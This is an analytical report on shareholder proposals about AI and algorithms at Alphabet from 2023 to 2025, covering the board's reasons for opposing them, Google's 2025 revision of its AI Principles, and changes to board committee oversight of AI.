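# Alphabet's Board and Shareholder Proposals on AI, 2023–2025

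## What investors asked Alphabet to do about AI

Shareholders of Alphabet Inc., the parent company of Google, vote at its annual meeting on proposals from other shareholders. Between 2023 and 2025, nine of these proposals concerned algorithms or artificial intelligence, one of them only in part. Most of the investors behind them wanted the company to publish a study or report, such as an outside study of how its advertising systems affect people's rights or a yearly report on misinformation. The board recommended voting against all nine, and none passed.

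### How a proposal reaches the ballot

A shareholder proposal, which Alphabet's documents call a stockholder proposal, is a request that an investor places on the ballot of the annual meeting. Most shareholders vote by proxy before the meeting, relying on the proxy statement, in which the company sets out each item and the board's recommendation. Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, requires companies to print eligible proposals there. Under the SEC's *Shareholder proposals*, the text of that rule, an investor can qualify with as little as $2,000 of stock after owning it for three years. The threshold is $15,000 after two years and $25,000 after one. Each investor may file one proposal per meeting, and the proposal and its supporting argument together may not exceed 500 words. This limit helps explain why the texts are so compressed and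 leave much of their evidence to footnoted links to newspapers.

A company that wants to exclude a shareholder proposal must give the SEC its reasons and bears the burden of proof. There are 13 permitted grounds, including that the proposal concerns ordinary business operations or that the company has already substantially done what the investor wants. A company may exclude a repeat proposal if its most recent vote was below 5% after one appearance, 15% after two, or 25% after three or more. In practice, companies ask for a no-action letter, in which SEC staff agree not to recommend enforcement if the company omits the proposal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026).

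When a proposal goes on the ballot, the board may print a statement beside it explaining why it recommends voting against. The proponent (the investor who filed the proposal, or an organisation that filed it for them) normally sees this statement at least 30 days before the company files its final proxy statement, and can complain to the SEC about any false or misleading claims in it.

Even a majority vote would not have bound Alphabet's board. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the SEC concluded long ago that state law generally stops shareholders from ordering a company to act, so nearly all proposals are requests. On 16 September 2026, the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) proposed abolishing the federal rule on shareholder proposals and leaving the matter to state law and companies' own governing documents. This was still a proposal on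 20 November, the date of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter on Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation* (2026).

A majority is also unusually hard to reach at Alphabet. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. Alphabet's *Notice of 2025 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2025) lists about 5.82 billion Class A shares and 856 million Class B shares as of April 2025. Class B therefore made up about 13% of the voting stock but held nearly 60% of the votes. To pass, a proposal needs a majority of the voting power that takes part in the meeting and is entitled to vote on the item. With full turnout, a proposal would fail if all Class B holders voted against it, even if every Class A holder voted for it. Abstentions count as votes against. Shares whose brokers have no voting instructions are not counted, and signed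 proxy cards with no choice marked are voted as the board recommends.

### The AI Principles of 2018

Several proponents held the company to its own promises, above all the AI Principles, which Google published in 2018 and called "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". The principles set seven objectives for AI: social benefit, avoidance of unfair bias, safety, accountability to people, privacy by design, scientific excellence, and availability for uses that accord with the principles. On bias, Google promised to seek to avoid unjust effects on people, and its list of sensitive characteristics included political and religious belief as well as race and gender. Google also named four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people,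 surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The principles still allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue. Google revised the document in February 2025, less than three months before the last four of the nine proposals went out to shareholders.

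### The nine proposals

The table draws on Alphabet's 2023, 2024 and 2025 proxy statements. A human rights impact assessment is a study of how a company's products or practices affect people's rights. Here, an independent third party would carry out the study for publication.

| Year | No. | Lead filer | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | Shareholder Association for Research & Education (SHARE), for the United Church of Canada Pension Plan | Human rights impact assessment of targeted advertising |
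| 2023 | 12 | Trillium Asset Management, for the John Hancock ESG Large Cap Core Fund | More quantitative and qualitative disclosure about algorithmic systems |
| 2024 | 11 | Trillium ESG Global Equity Fund | Amend the Audit and Compliance Committee's charter to cover AI and the AI Principles |
| 2024 | 12 | Arjuna Capital, for Stephen Schewel | Annual report on misinformation and disinformation through generative AI |
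| 2024 | 13 | SHARE, for the same pension plan | Human rights impact assessment of AI-driven targeted advertising |
| 2025 | 9 | Zevin Asset Management, for Denise Bergman and Pamela Rogers | Independent report on checks into customers' use of products in conflict-affected and high-risk areas (only partly about AI) |
| 2025 | 10 | Inspire Investing, for William C. Cunningham | Report on oversight of religious and political bias in generative AI |
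| 2025 | 11 | National Legal and Policy Center | Annual report on unethical or improper use of external data in AI |
| 2025 | 12 | SHARE, for the same pension plan | The advertising assessment again |

The two 2023 proposals, from SHARE and Trillium, were about algorithms that choose what people see. Proposals first addressed generative AI, which produces text or images on demand, in 2024. In 2025 another shareholder gave notice of a proposal about preloading AI apps in Android, Google's phone operating system. It was to be raised at the meeting, and Alphabet did not print it as a numbered item. The executives who held shareholders' proxies intended to vote them against it.

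### The case from human rights, elections and regulation

SHARE made its case three years in a row, beginning with the scale of Alphabet's advertising, which brought in about 80% of revenue in 2021 and 2022 and more than 75% in 2023. Algorithms decide who sees which ad. SHARE argued that such systems worsen discrimination, and that third-party cookies, the small files that let outside firms follow a user from site to site, accumulate personal data. Google had already said publicly that human rights were part of its processes across the company, and SHARE wanted to know how that applied to the company's main source of income. In 2019 Google had published a summary of an outside human rights impact assessment of an algorithm that recognises celebrities' faces, and SHARE argued that advertising systems that reach billions of people deserve the same. This is probably the best argument in the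 three texts, because it relies on a method Google had already accepted for a much smaller product and does not require anyone to prove harm first.

SHARE changed the wording of its proposal over the three years. The 2023 text that Alphabet printed concerned targeted advertising in general and discussed at length FLoC, a replacement for cookies that Google had scrapped over privacy concerns, and its successor, Topics API. SHARE added "artificial intelligence-driven" to the request only in 2024. It had shareholders "direct" the board in 2023 and 2024 and "request" in 2025, which probably made little practical difference. In the first two versions SHARE wrote that algorithmic targeting "often" led to discrimination, and in the third, more cautiously, that it "can". SHARE gave no example of discrimination by Google's own advertising systems in any version.

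SHARE also based its case on regulation. In 2023 it warned that laws in Europe and the United States might severely restrict or even ban targeted advertising. In 2024, in the text in Alphabet's proxy statement, it cited the EU's Digital Services Act and the coming AI Act. It wrote that the AI Act would require a fundamental rights assessment for high-risk systems, including some used in targeted advertising. In 2025 SHARE dropped that claim and wrote only that the AI Act would regulate the development and use of AI, but it made a stronger case about Alphabet's own disclosures. It pointed out that Alphabet had announced more than 30 new advertising features and products in a single quarter, and argued that shareholders could not tell what human rights checks any of them had gone through. It also wrote that Alphabet's annual report on ad safety did not make clear which of the company's platforms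 had produced the bad ads.

Trillium's 2023 proposal was broader. It asked Alphabet to disclose more numbers and more explanation about its algorithmic systems. It left the details to management but suggested covering error rates, how the systems target ads, and their effects on users' speech. Trillium cited a 2021 finding by The Markup, a news site, that Google Ads blocked advertisers from using 83.9% of social and racial justice terms. It also cited a New Zealand royal commission's finding that YouTube content had radicalised the man who killed 51 people at mosques in Christchurch in 2019. Because the first example concerns too much blocking and the second too little, together they support a request for error rates better than a request for stricter rules. Trillium also wrote that Google had fired Timnit Gebru, co-lead of its AI ethics team, after research which found that the company's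 technology could perpetuate racism and sexism.

Trillium's 2024 request was the only one of the nine that would have changed how the board itself works. The Audit and Compliance Committee, which oversaw major risks for the board, already had data privacy and human rights in its charter. Trillium wanted the charter to make the committee responsible for AI too, and for ensuring that management fully carried out the AI Principles. Its evidence was mostly about Google's haste. In August 2023 the New York Times had reported that Google was testing generative AI on at least 21 kinds of personal and professional task, including life advice, which the paper saw as a retreat from the company's earlier caution. The next month Google connected its chatbot Bard to users' email and documents, and a prominent commentator called the result "a mess". Neither report shows a breach of a particular principle.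 Trillium's stronger argument is that the Principles will sometimes conflict with Alphabet's financial goals, and that outsiders cannot tell how the board resolves these conflicts.

Trillium also argued from the perspective of investors who own shares across the whole market. If Alphabet profits from an AI product that damages other companies or the wider economy, these investors may lose more on their other holdings than they gain on their Alphabet shares. On that view, they should judge a proposal by its effect on their whole portfolio as well as on Alphabet. The argument would justify considerable outside pressure on the company, but Trillium gave it only one sentence and no figures.

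Arjuna Capital wrote its proposal with the 2024 elections in the United States, India, Mexico and Russia in mind. It cited the consultancy Eurasia Group, which had ranked generative AI as the third-highest political risk in the world, and a press report that the technology cuts the cost of believable misinformation by several orders of magnitude. It also cited a test in which Google's Palm chat system made things up 27% of the time, the worst result among the systems tested, and academic research that found AI companies' guardrails less sturdy than developers seemed to believe. The proposal covered both the falsehoods that chatbots produce by mistake and the lies that propagandists use them to write, although a chatbot used for propaganda may be working as intended. It also covered AI tools that aim political ads at particular voters. Arjuna asked for a yearly report on the risks to Alphabet's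 finances and to public welfare, the steps the company planned in response, and how it would measure their effect.

Arjuna also made a more specific legal argument, which could concern shareholders with no view on elections. Section 230, a provision of US law, has historically protected online platforms from liability for what other people post, but Arjuna wrote that legal experts thought it unlikely to cover content that Alphabet's own technology generates. If they are right, Google faces a legal risk when it answers a question in its model's words that it does not face when it links to someone else's page.

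Zevin Asset Management's 2025 proposal belongs with this group, though it is only partly about AI. Zevin asked for an independent report on how Alphabet finds out whether customers in conflict-affected and high-risk areas use its products for surveillance, censorship or military purposes in ways that contribute to human rights harms. Two of its five examples involve AI. One is US border authorities' use of Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI applications, in a surveillance system. The other is Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government that, according to press reports, had supported facial recognition and AI-assisted targeting by the Israeli military. The remaining examples are data centres in Saudi Arabia, a Chinese surveillance company, and YouTube's compliance with removal requests from Russia. Zevin complained that Alphabet promises transparency in its human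 rights policy, but investors have no information on how these customers expose the company to risk.

### The case from privacy and free speech

Two of the proponents on the 2025 ballot were from the political right. One, the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative non-profit group, argued that AI developers need more high-quality data than the public internet may hold, and might therefore get it by unethical or illegal means. It considered Alphabet a bad risk because of its record. In the text that Alphabet printed, the Center cited an Irish inquiry, on behalf of the EU, into one of the company's AI models; the settlement of a lawsuit over tracking people in their browsers' private mode; the decision to keep third-party cookies in Chrome after advertisers raised concerns; and long-standing ties with US intelligence agencies. Only the Irish inquiry is about AI. How much the other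 items count depends on whether one thinks a company's habits with browsing data predict its habits with training data. The Center's commercial argument is easier to accept. It said that developers who use data ethically will earn consumers' trust, and that Alphabet's high valuation depends on its position in AI.

Inspire Investing, a Christian investment firm, was concerned with what AI systems refuse to produce. It quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world". If he is even roughly right, whoever writes the rules for a chatbot's answers has great influence over what people can read and discuss. Inspire objected that AI companies' policies on "misinformation" and "hate speech" are so vague that a company can use them to justify suppressing views on subjects such as COVID-19, women's sports or abortion. It cited Alphabet's commitment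 to the free-speech and conscience articles of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the 2018 principle against unfair bias, which mentions political and religious belief by name, and the well-known case in which Google's Gemini generated pictures of America's founding fathers and of Nazis as Black people. Inspire asked for a report on how Alphabet oversees the risk of religious and political bias, and on whether such bias might affect people's civil rights.

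### Where the groups overlap and where they conflict

The two groups' proposals overlap more than their politics would suggest. The Center's request follows Arjuna's from the year before almost clause by clause. It has the same annual schedule, covers the same risks to operations, finances and public welfare, and includes the same question about measuring results, but it replaces "misinformation" with improper use of data. SHARE and the Center both complained about third-party cookies, and the Center and Zevin both complained about surveillance. Zevin and Inspire objected to governments pressing technology companies to remove speech. Trillium and Inspire cited the same New York Times article on Google's life-advice project. All of them argued in some form that Alphabet's public commitments are hard to check from outside.

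Arjuna thought guardrails were too weak to stop falsehoods, while Inspire thought they already blocked legitimate opinion. As evidence that "the loudest voices" want more censorship, Inspire noted that Alphabet's shareholders had asked for a report on AI misinformation the year before, with a footnote to the 2024 proxy statement. That request was Arjuna's. SHARE cited European law as a reason for Alphabet to examine its systems before regulators do, while Inspire listed laws in the EU among the pressures on companies to delete disfavoured speech.

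Neither Arjuna nor Inspire asked for a particular content policy, so Alphabet could have published both reports without contradicting itself. The two investors might even have agreed about the Gemini pictures, which were false and, in Inspire's view, ideological. They would have disagreed about the response, because Arjuna wanted Alphabet to set out what it would do about misinformation, and Inspire regards much of what companies do in the name of fighting misinformation as censorship.

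## Why the board recommended voting against

Alphabet's board printed opposing statements beside the nine proposals. They run to a page or two each and closely resemble one another. The board usually argued that Alphabet already oversees the risk in question, has safeguards against it and publishes enough about it. In 2023 it also argued, for the only time, that publishing more could do harm.

### Oversight already exists

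The board explained its oversight of AI most fully in Alphabet's *Notice of 2024 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2024). It was replying to Proposal 11, in which Trillium asked for the charter of the Audit and Compliance Committee to mention AI. The board described three levels of oversight. Inside the company, AI governance teams review problems with specialists in privacy, security, law and human rights. The committee oversees major risks and regularly hears from senior management about new AI technology and its use in products. The full board is ultimately responsible, and its meetings had "regularly and extensively" covered AI.

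The board concluded that AI was "already subsumed" in the charter's broad categories and that naming it would bring shareholders "no incremental benefit". It said that AI can affect almost every kind of risk the committee already watches, from finance and competition to child safety and human rights, and that broad categories keep the committee "nimble and flexible" as those risks change. It added that a charter's wording does not show how much time a committee spends on a subject. This position is reasonable for a company whose strategy depends on AI, since AI arguably belongs with the full board. But Trillium had also wanted the committee to ensure that management fully carried out the AI Principles. The board replied that doing so takes robust internal governance and that senior management oversees emerging AI issues, but it did not name a board committee that checks the result.

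The board had made a similar argument a year earlier, against a proposal that is not one of the nine. Harrington Investments, which listed AI among several concerns, wanted an independent assessment of the Audit Committee. In Alphabet's *Notice of 2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2023), the board wrote that the committee had a key role in overseeing AI risks and had met nine times in 2022. It also cited its own past evaluations, in which directors had found no significant problem with the committee's scope, and argued that outside reviewers who did not know the company "might actually distract" the directors from their work. So when Trillium asked to have AI oversight written into the committee's charter, the board had already told shareholders that it was part of the committee's job.

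The board pointed to Google's Human Rights Program in all three of its replies to SHARE's proposals on advertising (2023 Proposal 11, 2024 Proposal 13 and 2025 Proposal 12). The program is a central team that advises product teams, investigates possible effects on people's rights and consults outside experts. Senior management supervises the work, and the Audit Committee oversees human rights risks for the board. In 2025 the board gave nearly the same account in reply to Zevin's Proposal 9, although that proposal was about surveillance and military customers.

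In 2023 and 2024 the board stressed that responsibility for human rights was "specifically codified" in the Audit Committee's charter, treating the mention as evidence of oversight. This fits poorly with its 2024 reply to Trillium, which said that mentioning AI in the charter would make no difference. Alphabet did not use the phrase "specifically codified" in either of the 2025 replies that discuss the Human Rights Program, and simply listed human rights among the risks that the committee oversees.

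### Safeguards already exist

**Misinformation.** The board gave its most technical answer to Arjuna Capital's 2024 Proposal 12, on misinformation through generative AI. It conceded that large language models "occasionally produce incorrect or inaccurate outputs" and listed what Google does about them:

- Google trains its models further with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its answers, and with supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns from examples.
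- Testers inside and outside the company try to provoke bad answers, which is known as adversarial testing.
- Classifiers, which are programs that sort content into categories, detect and block problematic outputs.
- A "double check response" button in the Gemini chatbot lets users look for authoritative content through Google Search.

Google also had content rules for its models, and its terms of service prohibited misusing them. The board presented all this as a continuing process, with tests before launch and corrections afterwards.

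The board described separate measures for elections. Google directs users to official information on where and how to vote, and helps protect politicians and campaigns from cyberattacks. It prohibits demonstrably false claims that could undermine participation or trust in elections, whether made by a person or an AI system. Advertisers must disclose realistic synthetic content in election ads. Alphabet therefore had measures for both chatbot errors and deliberate propaganda, two problems that Arjuna had combined. The board gave no figures on how well any of these measures worked, although Arjuna had asked how Alphabet would measure their effect.

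The board responded most directly to SHARE's charge of discrimination by citing Google's ad-targeting rules. Advertisers of jobs, housing and credit may not choose or exclude their audience by gender, age, parental status, marital status or zip code. Google worked with the US housing department on these rules and extended them to consumer finance in 2024. Other policies prohibit personalising ads by sensitive categories such as race, religion or sexual orientation. SHARE's proposal covered Google's advertising worldwide, but the board specified in 2024 and 2025 that the rules on jobs, housing and credit apply in the United States and Canada. Its 2023 statement had given no geographical limit for them.

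In 2024, after SHARE added AI to its request, the board's response also described safeguards for ads made with generative AI. Google put an invisible watermark, SynthID, on images that advertisers generated in Google Ads. It did not allow advertisers to use its generative tools for ads about elections or in sensitive fields such as finance, employment and housing. Advertisers could base the generated text on their own material, such as an existing web page, and could review everything before it ran. In 2025 the board again mentioned advertiser review, but left out the watermark and the restriction on sensitive fields. The 2025 statement was shorter throughout, so these omissions don't show that Google had abandoned either measure.

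A bigger change concerned the Privacy Sandbox, Google's project to let advertisers rely less on third-party cookies. In 2023 it took up about half of the reply to SHARE. Alphabet wrote that Google had made legally binding commitments to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority about the project's design. The board acknowledged that these commitments addressed competition concerns, but argued that the regulator's supervision would also help protect consumers. It also wrote that Google had improved Topics API, the cookie replacement SHARE had criticised. The new version would omit sensitive topics such as health, race and sexuality, and make it harder to identify individual users.

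In its 2024 and 2025 replies to SHARE, the board referred more generally to "privacy enhancing technologies" and to work with privacy and competition authorities, without naming the Privacy Sandbox. In 2024 it also cited Alphabet's agreement to the White House's AI commitments, but it left this out in 2025. The board changed its evidence that it had already dealt with the problem, even though SHARE's request stayed largely the same for three years.

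**Training data.** The National Legal and Policy Center's 2025 Proposal 11 was about improper use of outside data in AI. According to Alphabet, Google keeps an "authoritative, comprehensive, and auditable" record of all its AI models and applications and the workflows that produce them. The record shows where the data behind each one came from and how Google used it. Google designed it to meet internal standards and new laws such as the EU's AI Act. Google also checks the data used in generative AI products before launch. Since 2023, website publishers have been able to use the Google-Extended control to keep their pages out of the training data for some of Google's AI products.

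The data record is probably the strongest item in this reply, because a company that knows where its data came from can at least find out whether it had a right to use it. The record would also make the Center's report easier to write. Much of the rest of the reply is about security, including Google's Secure AI Framework and an industry coalition with members such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Protecting an AI system from attackers is useful, but the Center was mainly worried about what the developer might do.

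### Alphabet already publishes enough

Trillium's 2023 Proposal 12 asked Alphabet for more information about its algorithms, and the board replied by listing what the company already provided: public guides to how Search and YouTube work, a quarterly report on how YouTube enforces its rules, a programme that gives researchers access to YouTube data, and the yearly Ads Safety Report on misuse of Google's advertising. Users could also see who had paid for an ad and block it. The board thought that explaining algorithms is useful and safe when a company says what they are for and how they work "in general terms".

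In its 2024 reply to Arjuna, the board relied on European regulation. Google already had to assess its risks under the EU's Digital Services Act and also reported under the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation. Alphabet had said in a 2023 reply about YouTube and online safety law that its first report under the Code was nearly 200 pages long. Given this existing reporting, a shareholder might well have wondered what another report would add.

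By 2025 the board was relying more on documents about particular models. Inspire Investing's Proposal 10 concerned religious and political bias in generative AI. In reply, the board cited *Our Approach to the Gemini App*, a 2024 Google statement, and Google's model cards, which are structured summaries of a model's development, testing and limits. The card for Gemini 1.5 Pro describes tests for harmful representations of people, and the card for the image generator Imagen 3 also discusses safety and representation. The board promised to keep improving and releasing such cards. Its reply did not mention religion or politics, and came closest with a commitment to AI that benefits all users "regardless of their viewpoints".

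In opposing Zevin's Proposal 9, the board cited the Google Transparency Report, which has counted requests from courts and governments since 2010, and Lumen, a Harvard project that publishes requests to remove material from the internet. These sources are relevant to Zevin's complaint about Russian removal requests but less useful on its main question of what customers do with Google's products. The board also cited Google's sixth annual Responsible AI Progress Report, from February 2025, which evidently belongs to the series the board had earlier called the AI Principles updates.

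### More disclosure could do harm

The board argued in 2023 that Trillium's request for more information on algorithms was risky as well as unnecessary. It said the details could reveal trade secrets, help people manipulate search rankings or get around Google's protections, harm users' privacy, and expose how the advertising business works. The board was plainly right that publishing exactly how Google ranks web pages would help people push bad pages to the top. The argument is weaker against some of the disclosures Trillium had suggested, such as an overall error rate, which would not help a spammer much.

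The board did not use this argument in any of its seven statements on the AI proposals of 2024 and 2025, probably because of how the proposals were worded. Trillium's 2023 proposal left the exact disclosures to management but had no clause allowing Alphabet to leave out confidential material. Every other proposal among the nine that sought a report or assessment let the company omit proprietary or confidential information, which removes most of the danger. The remaining proposal, Trillium's from 2024, was about the committee's charter and did not seek a report.

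The board also did not argue in those seven statements that a report would cost too much, though it did so on other subjects. In 2025 it called a requested climate report "duplicative and inefficient, administratively burdensome".

### The logic of "no additional benefit"

Most of the board's statements end by arguing that a report would add nothing useful to what already exists. The board wrote that a report would give shareholders no "additional useful information" (2023 Proposal 11 and 2024 Proposal 13) or no "additional benefit" (2025 Proposal 9), or that the proposal was "unnecessary" (2025 Proposal 10). This argument does not require the board to deny the risk, and the board mostly did not. In 2023 Alphabet acknowledged that AI "poses various and evolving complexities and risks", and in 2025 the board wrote that it took the dangers of improperly used data seriously.

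The board also did not contest most of the proponents' evidence. It did not dispute Arjuna's evidence on how often Google's chat system made things up, and it did not mention Project Nimbus, the Israeli government contract that Zevin had cited. It came closest to a rebuttal in 2023, when it told Trillium that numerous academic and journalistic studies had found Google's services to be reliable and free of improper bias, but it did not name the studies.

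This argument has clear advantages for persuading shareholders. The board did not have to argue over individual scandals in a short statement, and a shareholder who agreed with Arjuna that AI misinformation was dangerous could still vote with the board if the EU filings seemed good enough. But someone who thought Google's safeguards were excellent might also vote for a report, to have proof. Whether a report would add anything depends on what the existing documents contain, and the board mostly named them without quoting their findings.

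The board's reasoning resembles the SEC's ground for excluding proposals that a company has already substantially carried out. A company must prove that this ground applies to exclude a proposal, but the board only has to convince voters in an opposing statement.

### How the board used the AI Principles

The board cited the AI Principles in eight of its nine replies. The exception was the 2023 reply to SHARE, whose proposal did not yet mention AI by name. The table covers the nine replies and the opening pages of Alphabet's three proxy statements.

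| Year | Where | How Alphabet described the Principles | What they were meant to support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Letter from the board's chair | Alphabet was "among the first" to adopt such principles | The company develops AI responsibly |
| 2023 | Opening summary | They put safety and avoiding harm "above business considerations" | Alphabet takes AI's risks seriously |
| 2023 | Proposal 12 (algorithms) | A commitment to AI that is socially beneficial, accountable and free of unfair bias | Alphabet already publishes enough |
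| 2024 | Letter from the board's chair | They guide the board's work with management on AI | The board is closely involved |
| 2024 | Opening summary | Again "above business considerations", with yearly updates since 2019 | Alphabet has a record of transparency |
| 2024 | Proposal 11 (committee charter) | They guide "our bold and responsible approach to AI" | Management already has AI under control |
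| 2024 | Proposal 12 (misinformation) | A way "to hold ourselves accountable", with a list of excluded applications | The Principles already address Arjuna's concerns |
| 2024 | Proposal 13 (advertising) | A promise not to build AI whose purpose violates human rights principles | New advertising tools respect human rights |
| 2025 | Proposal 9 (conflict areas) | Benefits should "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" | Rules already govern work with customers, including governments |
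| 2025 | Proposal 10 (bias) | "Recently updated" and "long-standing" | Google's AI is for users of all viewpoints |
| 2025 | Proposal 11 (data) | They inform Google's work with other organisations | Google protects privacy and security |
| 2025 | Proposal 12 (advertising) | They inform "in part" its work on advertising privacy | Existing policies already address SHARE's concerns |

The Principles became less prominent in 2025. The chair's letter that year mentioned controls, risk assessments and privacy policies but not the Principles, and the summary no longer included the claim that the Principles come before business considerations.

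The board also described Google's AI Principles differently in 2025 than it had in 2024. In 2024 it twice cited applications that Google had promised not to pursue. In 2025, after Google had revised the principles, the board cited no such promise in any of its four replies, even to Zevin, who was asking about surveillance and military use. In 2024 Alphabet wrote that Google would not design or deploy AI "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". In 2025 the board wrote that Google used human oversight, due diligence and feedback to "align with" those principles of law and human rights. The board mentioned that the AI Principles had changed only in its reply to Inspire, and it did not say how.

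## Whether Alphabet's existing principles, oversight and reports answer the requests

Several proponents replied to the board in exempt solicitations, which are letters that investors file publicly with the SEC to urge other shareholders to vote a certain way, without collecting their votes. The proponents doubted that the AI Principles commit Google to anything, that directors oversee AI well enough without a written mandate, and that Alphabet already publishes the information they wanted. The board has a fair case that Alphabet already publishes this information, except about advertising, but a poor case that the Principles are firm commitments.

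### Are the AI Principles a firm commitment?

In 2024 the board cited Google's list of excluded applications in opposing both Arjuna's and SHARE's proposals. Open MIC, a non-profit that had co-filed Arjuna's proposal, welcomed the Principles in *Generative AI & Disinformation* (2024) but objected that such commitments do not by themselves show that a company manages its technology responsibly. Google removed the list eight months after the 2024 annual meeting.

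The 2018 text had seven objectives and four exclusions. The February 2025 text has three headings (bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress) and no exclusions. Google now promises to develop and deploy AI where the likely overall benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks".

Google's 2018 Principles already allowed it to proceed despite a material risk of harm if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. But this exception applied to only one of the four exclusions, the one on technologies likely to cause overall harm, and not to those on weapons, surveillance and international law. Since 2025 Google has weighed benefits against risks in every case, so the Principles no longer rule out any weapon in advance.

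Google also shortened its promise to avoid unfair bias by removing the list of sensitive characteristics, which had included political and religious belief. Inspire Investing relied on the 2018 principle in its 2025 proposal, probably because it filed before the change.

Google's stated reasons were largely geopolitical. In a blog post on 4 February 2025, James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. They added that AI had grown since 2018 from a niche research topic into a technology that billions of people use. These reasons explain why Google might want more defence work, but they explain less well why it dropped its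 exclusion of surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

In the opening summary of *Stockholder Proposal Number 12 Regarding Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2025), SHARE quoted Google's 2018 promise on international law and human rights as a current commitment, although Google had withdrawn it almost three months earlier. Later in the document, SHARE reported that Google had removed the passage on applications it would not pursue, and said that the effect on advertising remained to be seen. A SHARE director took the same cautious view in Proxy Preview's *Alphabet's AI-Driven Target Ads Pose Human Rights Risks* (2025), but described the old pledge as one against using AI "for weapons or surveillance", although Google had never ruled out all surveillance.

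The board can fairly answer that it never called the Principles permanent, and that Google said in 2018 it would adapt its approach as it learned. Google also still says it respects the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and upholds the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a standard for how companies should handle their effects on people. No proponent identified an advertising product that the old exclusions would have barred but the new test would allow.

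Still, the revision showed that the list was only current policy, which Google could change. A shareholder who voted with the board in June 2024 because of the excluded applications had that assurance for eight months. In April 2025 Alphabet opposed Zevin's proposal on conflict areas partly on the grounds that it regularly reviews its "policies and principles", which would do little to reassure an investor who disliked the latest review. A year later, in its reply to a proposal on misinformation, Alphabet (2026) wrote that the AI Principles, first published in 2018, "continue to guide" its vision. It did not mention there, or in its reply to the proposal on AI oversight, that Google had rewritten them.

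Alphabet could largely settle this dispute by disclosing who must approve a change to the Principles and promising to notify shareholders of the next one. It could also publish examples of projects that Google refused or altered because the risks were too great, since outsiders cannot otherwise tell whether the new test ever stops a project.

### Is oversight secure without naming AI in a charter?

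In the same 2024 document, the board said that naming AI in the Audit Committee's charter would bring no benefit and that the charter "specifically codified" responsibility for human rights. These positions can be at least partly reconciled. The charter was organised by type of risk. Human rights is one such type, while AI is a technology that can cause many types of risk, so a charter might sensibly name only human rights. In addition, the board had said only that a charter does not show how much time a committee spends on a subject, and a charter can still show who is responsible for that subject.

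But this defence weakens the board's case against Trillium. If naming human rights made clear who was responsible for them, naming AI would have done the same for AI, so the board's claim of "no incremental benefit" was too strong. Trillium also wanted to add a duty to check that management carried out the AI Principles, which the charter's broad categories of risk did not obviously include.

The board left the "specifically codified" sentence out of its 2025 replies, but in April 2025 Alphabet still wrote that the committee had "primary responsibility" for overseeing risks to civil and human rights. That responsibility moved in October. According to SHARE (2026), in an exempt solicitation for a new proposal, the move followed the settlement of a derivative lawsuit, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf. The shareholders had accused the directors of allowing anticompetitive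 behaviour in advertising, search and Google's app store. Alphabet agreed to spend $500 million over ten years and to divide oversight of regulatory risk and compliance between two committees.

The table compares the committee's role in Alphabet's 2025 proxy statement with the arrangement that Alphabet and SHARE described in 2026.

| Subject | April 2025 | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal, regulatory and compliance risk | Audit and Compliance Committee | New Risk and Compliance Committee |
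| Financial risk | Audit and Compliance Committee | Audit Committee |
| Civil and human rights | Audit and Compliance Committee, with "primary responsibility" | No longer in the Audit Committee's charter; the full board answers for human rights risks from AI |
| AI | Full board, with the committee covering it under broader headings | Full board, with parts of the subject spread over three committees |

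SHARE wrote in its proposal that Alphabet had amended the charters of both the Audit Committee and the Risk and Compliance Committee to remove oversight of civil and human rights. In its letter, it wrote only that the Audit Committee's charter had lost this language, which dated from 2020. The letter is probably more accurate, because the Risk and Compliance Committee was new in October 2025 and had no earlier charter to amend. SHARE acknowledged that the restructuring was intended to strengthen compliance.

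For the 2026 meeting, SHARE asked Alphabet to add AI to the Audit Committee's charter. The committee would formally oversee responsible AI development and AI's risks to human rights, review how Alphabet carries out its AI policies, and discuss significant matters with the full board. The request closely resembles Trillium's from 2024, but SHARE could now argue that the charter no longer mentioned human rights either.

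The board again recommended voting against the proposal. Alphabet replied that the entire board, "not just a single committee", oversees AI strategy. The Risk and Compliance Committee considers AI "as needed" within its wider work on legal, reputational and similar risks. The Audit Committee covers financial matters and infrastructure, and the Compensation Committee covers AI talent. The board added that its directors' technical expertise made "prescriptive charter updates unnecessary".

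The board is right on one detail, SHARE's choice of the Audit Committee to oversee AI. Alphabet had just moved legal and compliance risk to the Risk and Compliance Committee when SHARE made its request, and that committee would now be the more natural place. SHARE avoided this problem in its letter, where it argued more generally for wording in the "relevant" charters.

The board also argued for oversight by all the directors, which makes sense when AI affects the whole business. But when it described the directors' expertise, it began with the two co-founders and the chief executive, none of whom is independent. A committee of independent directors is useful partly because it can question management. The board also argued that broad charters keep committees "nimble and flexible". It had used the same phrase in 2024, when the charter named human rights, so naming a subject evidently did not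 make the committee inflexible.

SHARE's evidence about other companies supports its case only moderately. It cited a 2026 Glass Lewis study in which 63% of S&P 100 companies had assigned AI to a particular board committee. Almost half of the US investors surveyed thought that a charter or similar document should set out the board's oversight of AI. Alphabet's arrangement is therefore less common among its peers, but more than half of those investors did not ask for such a document.

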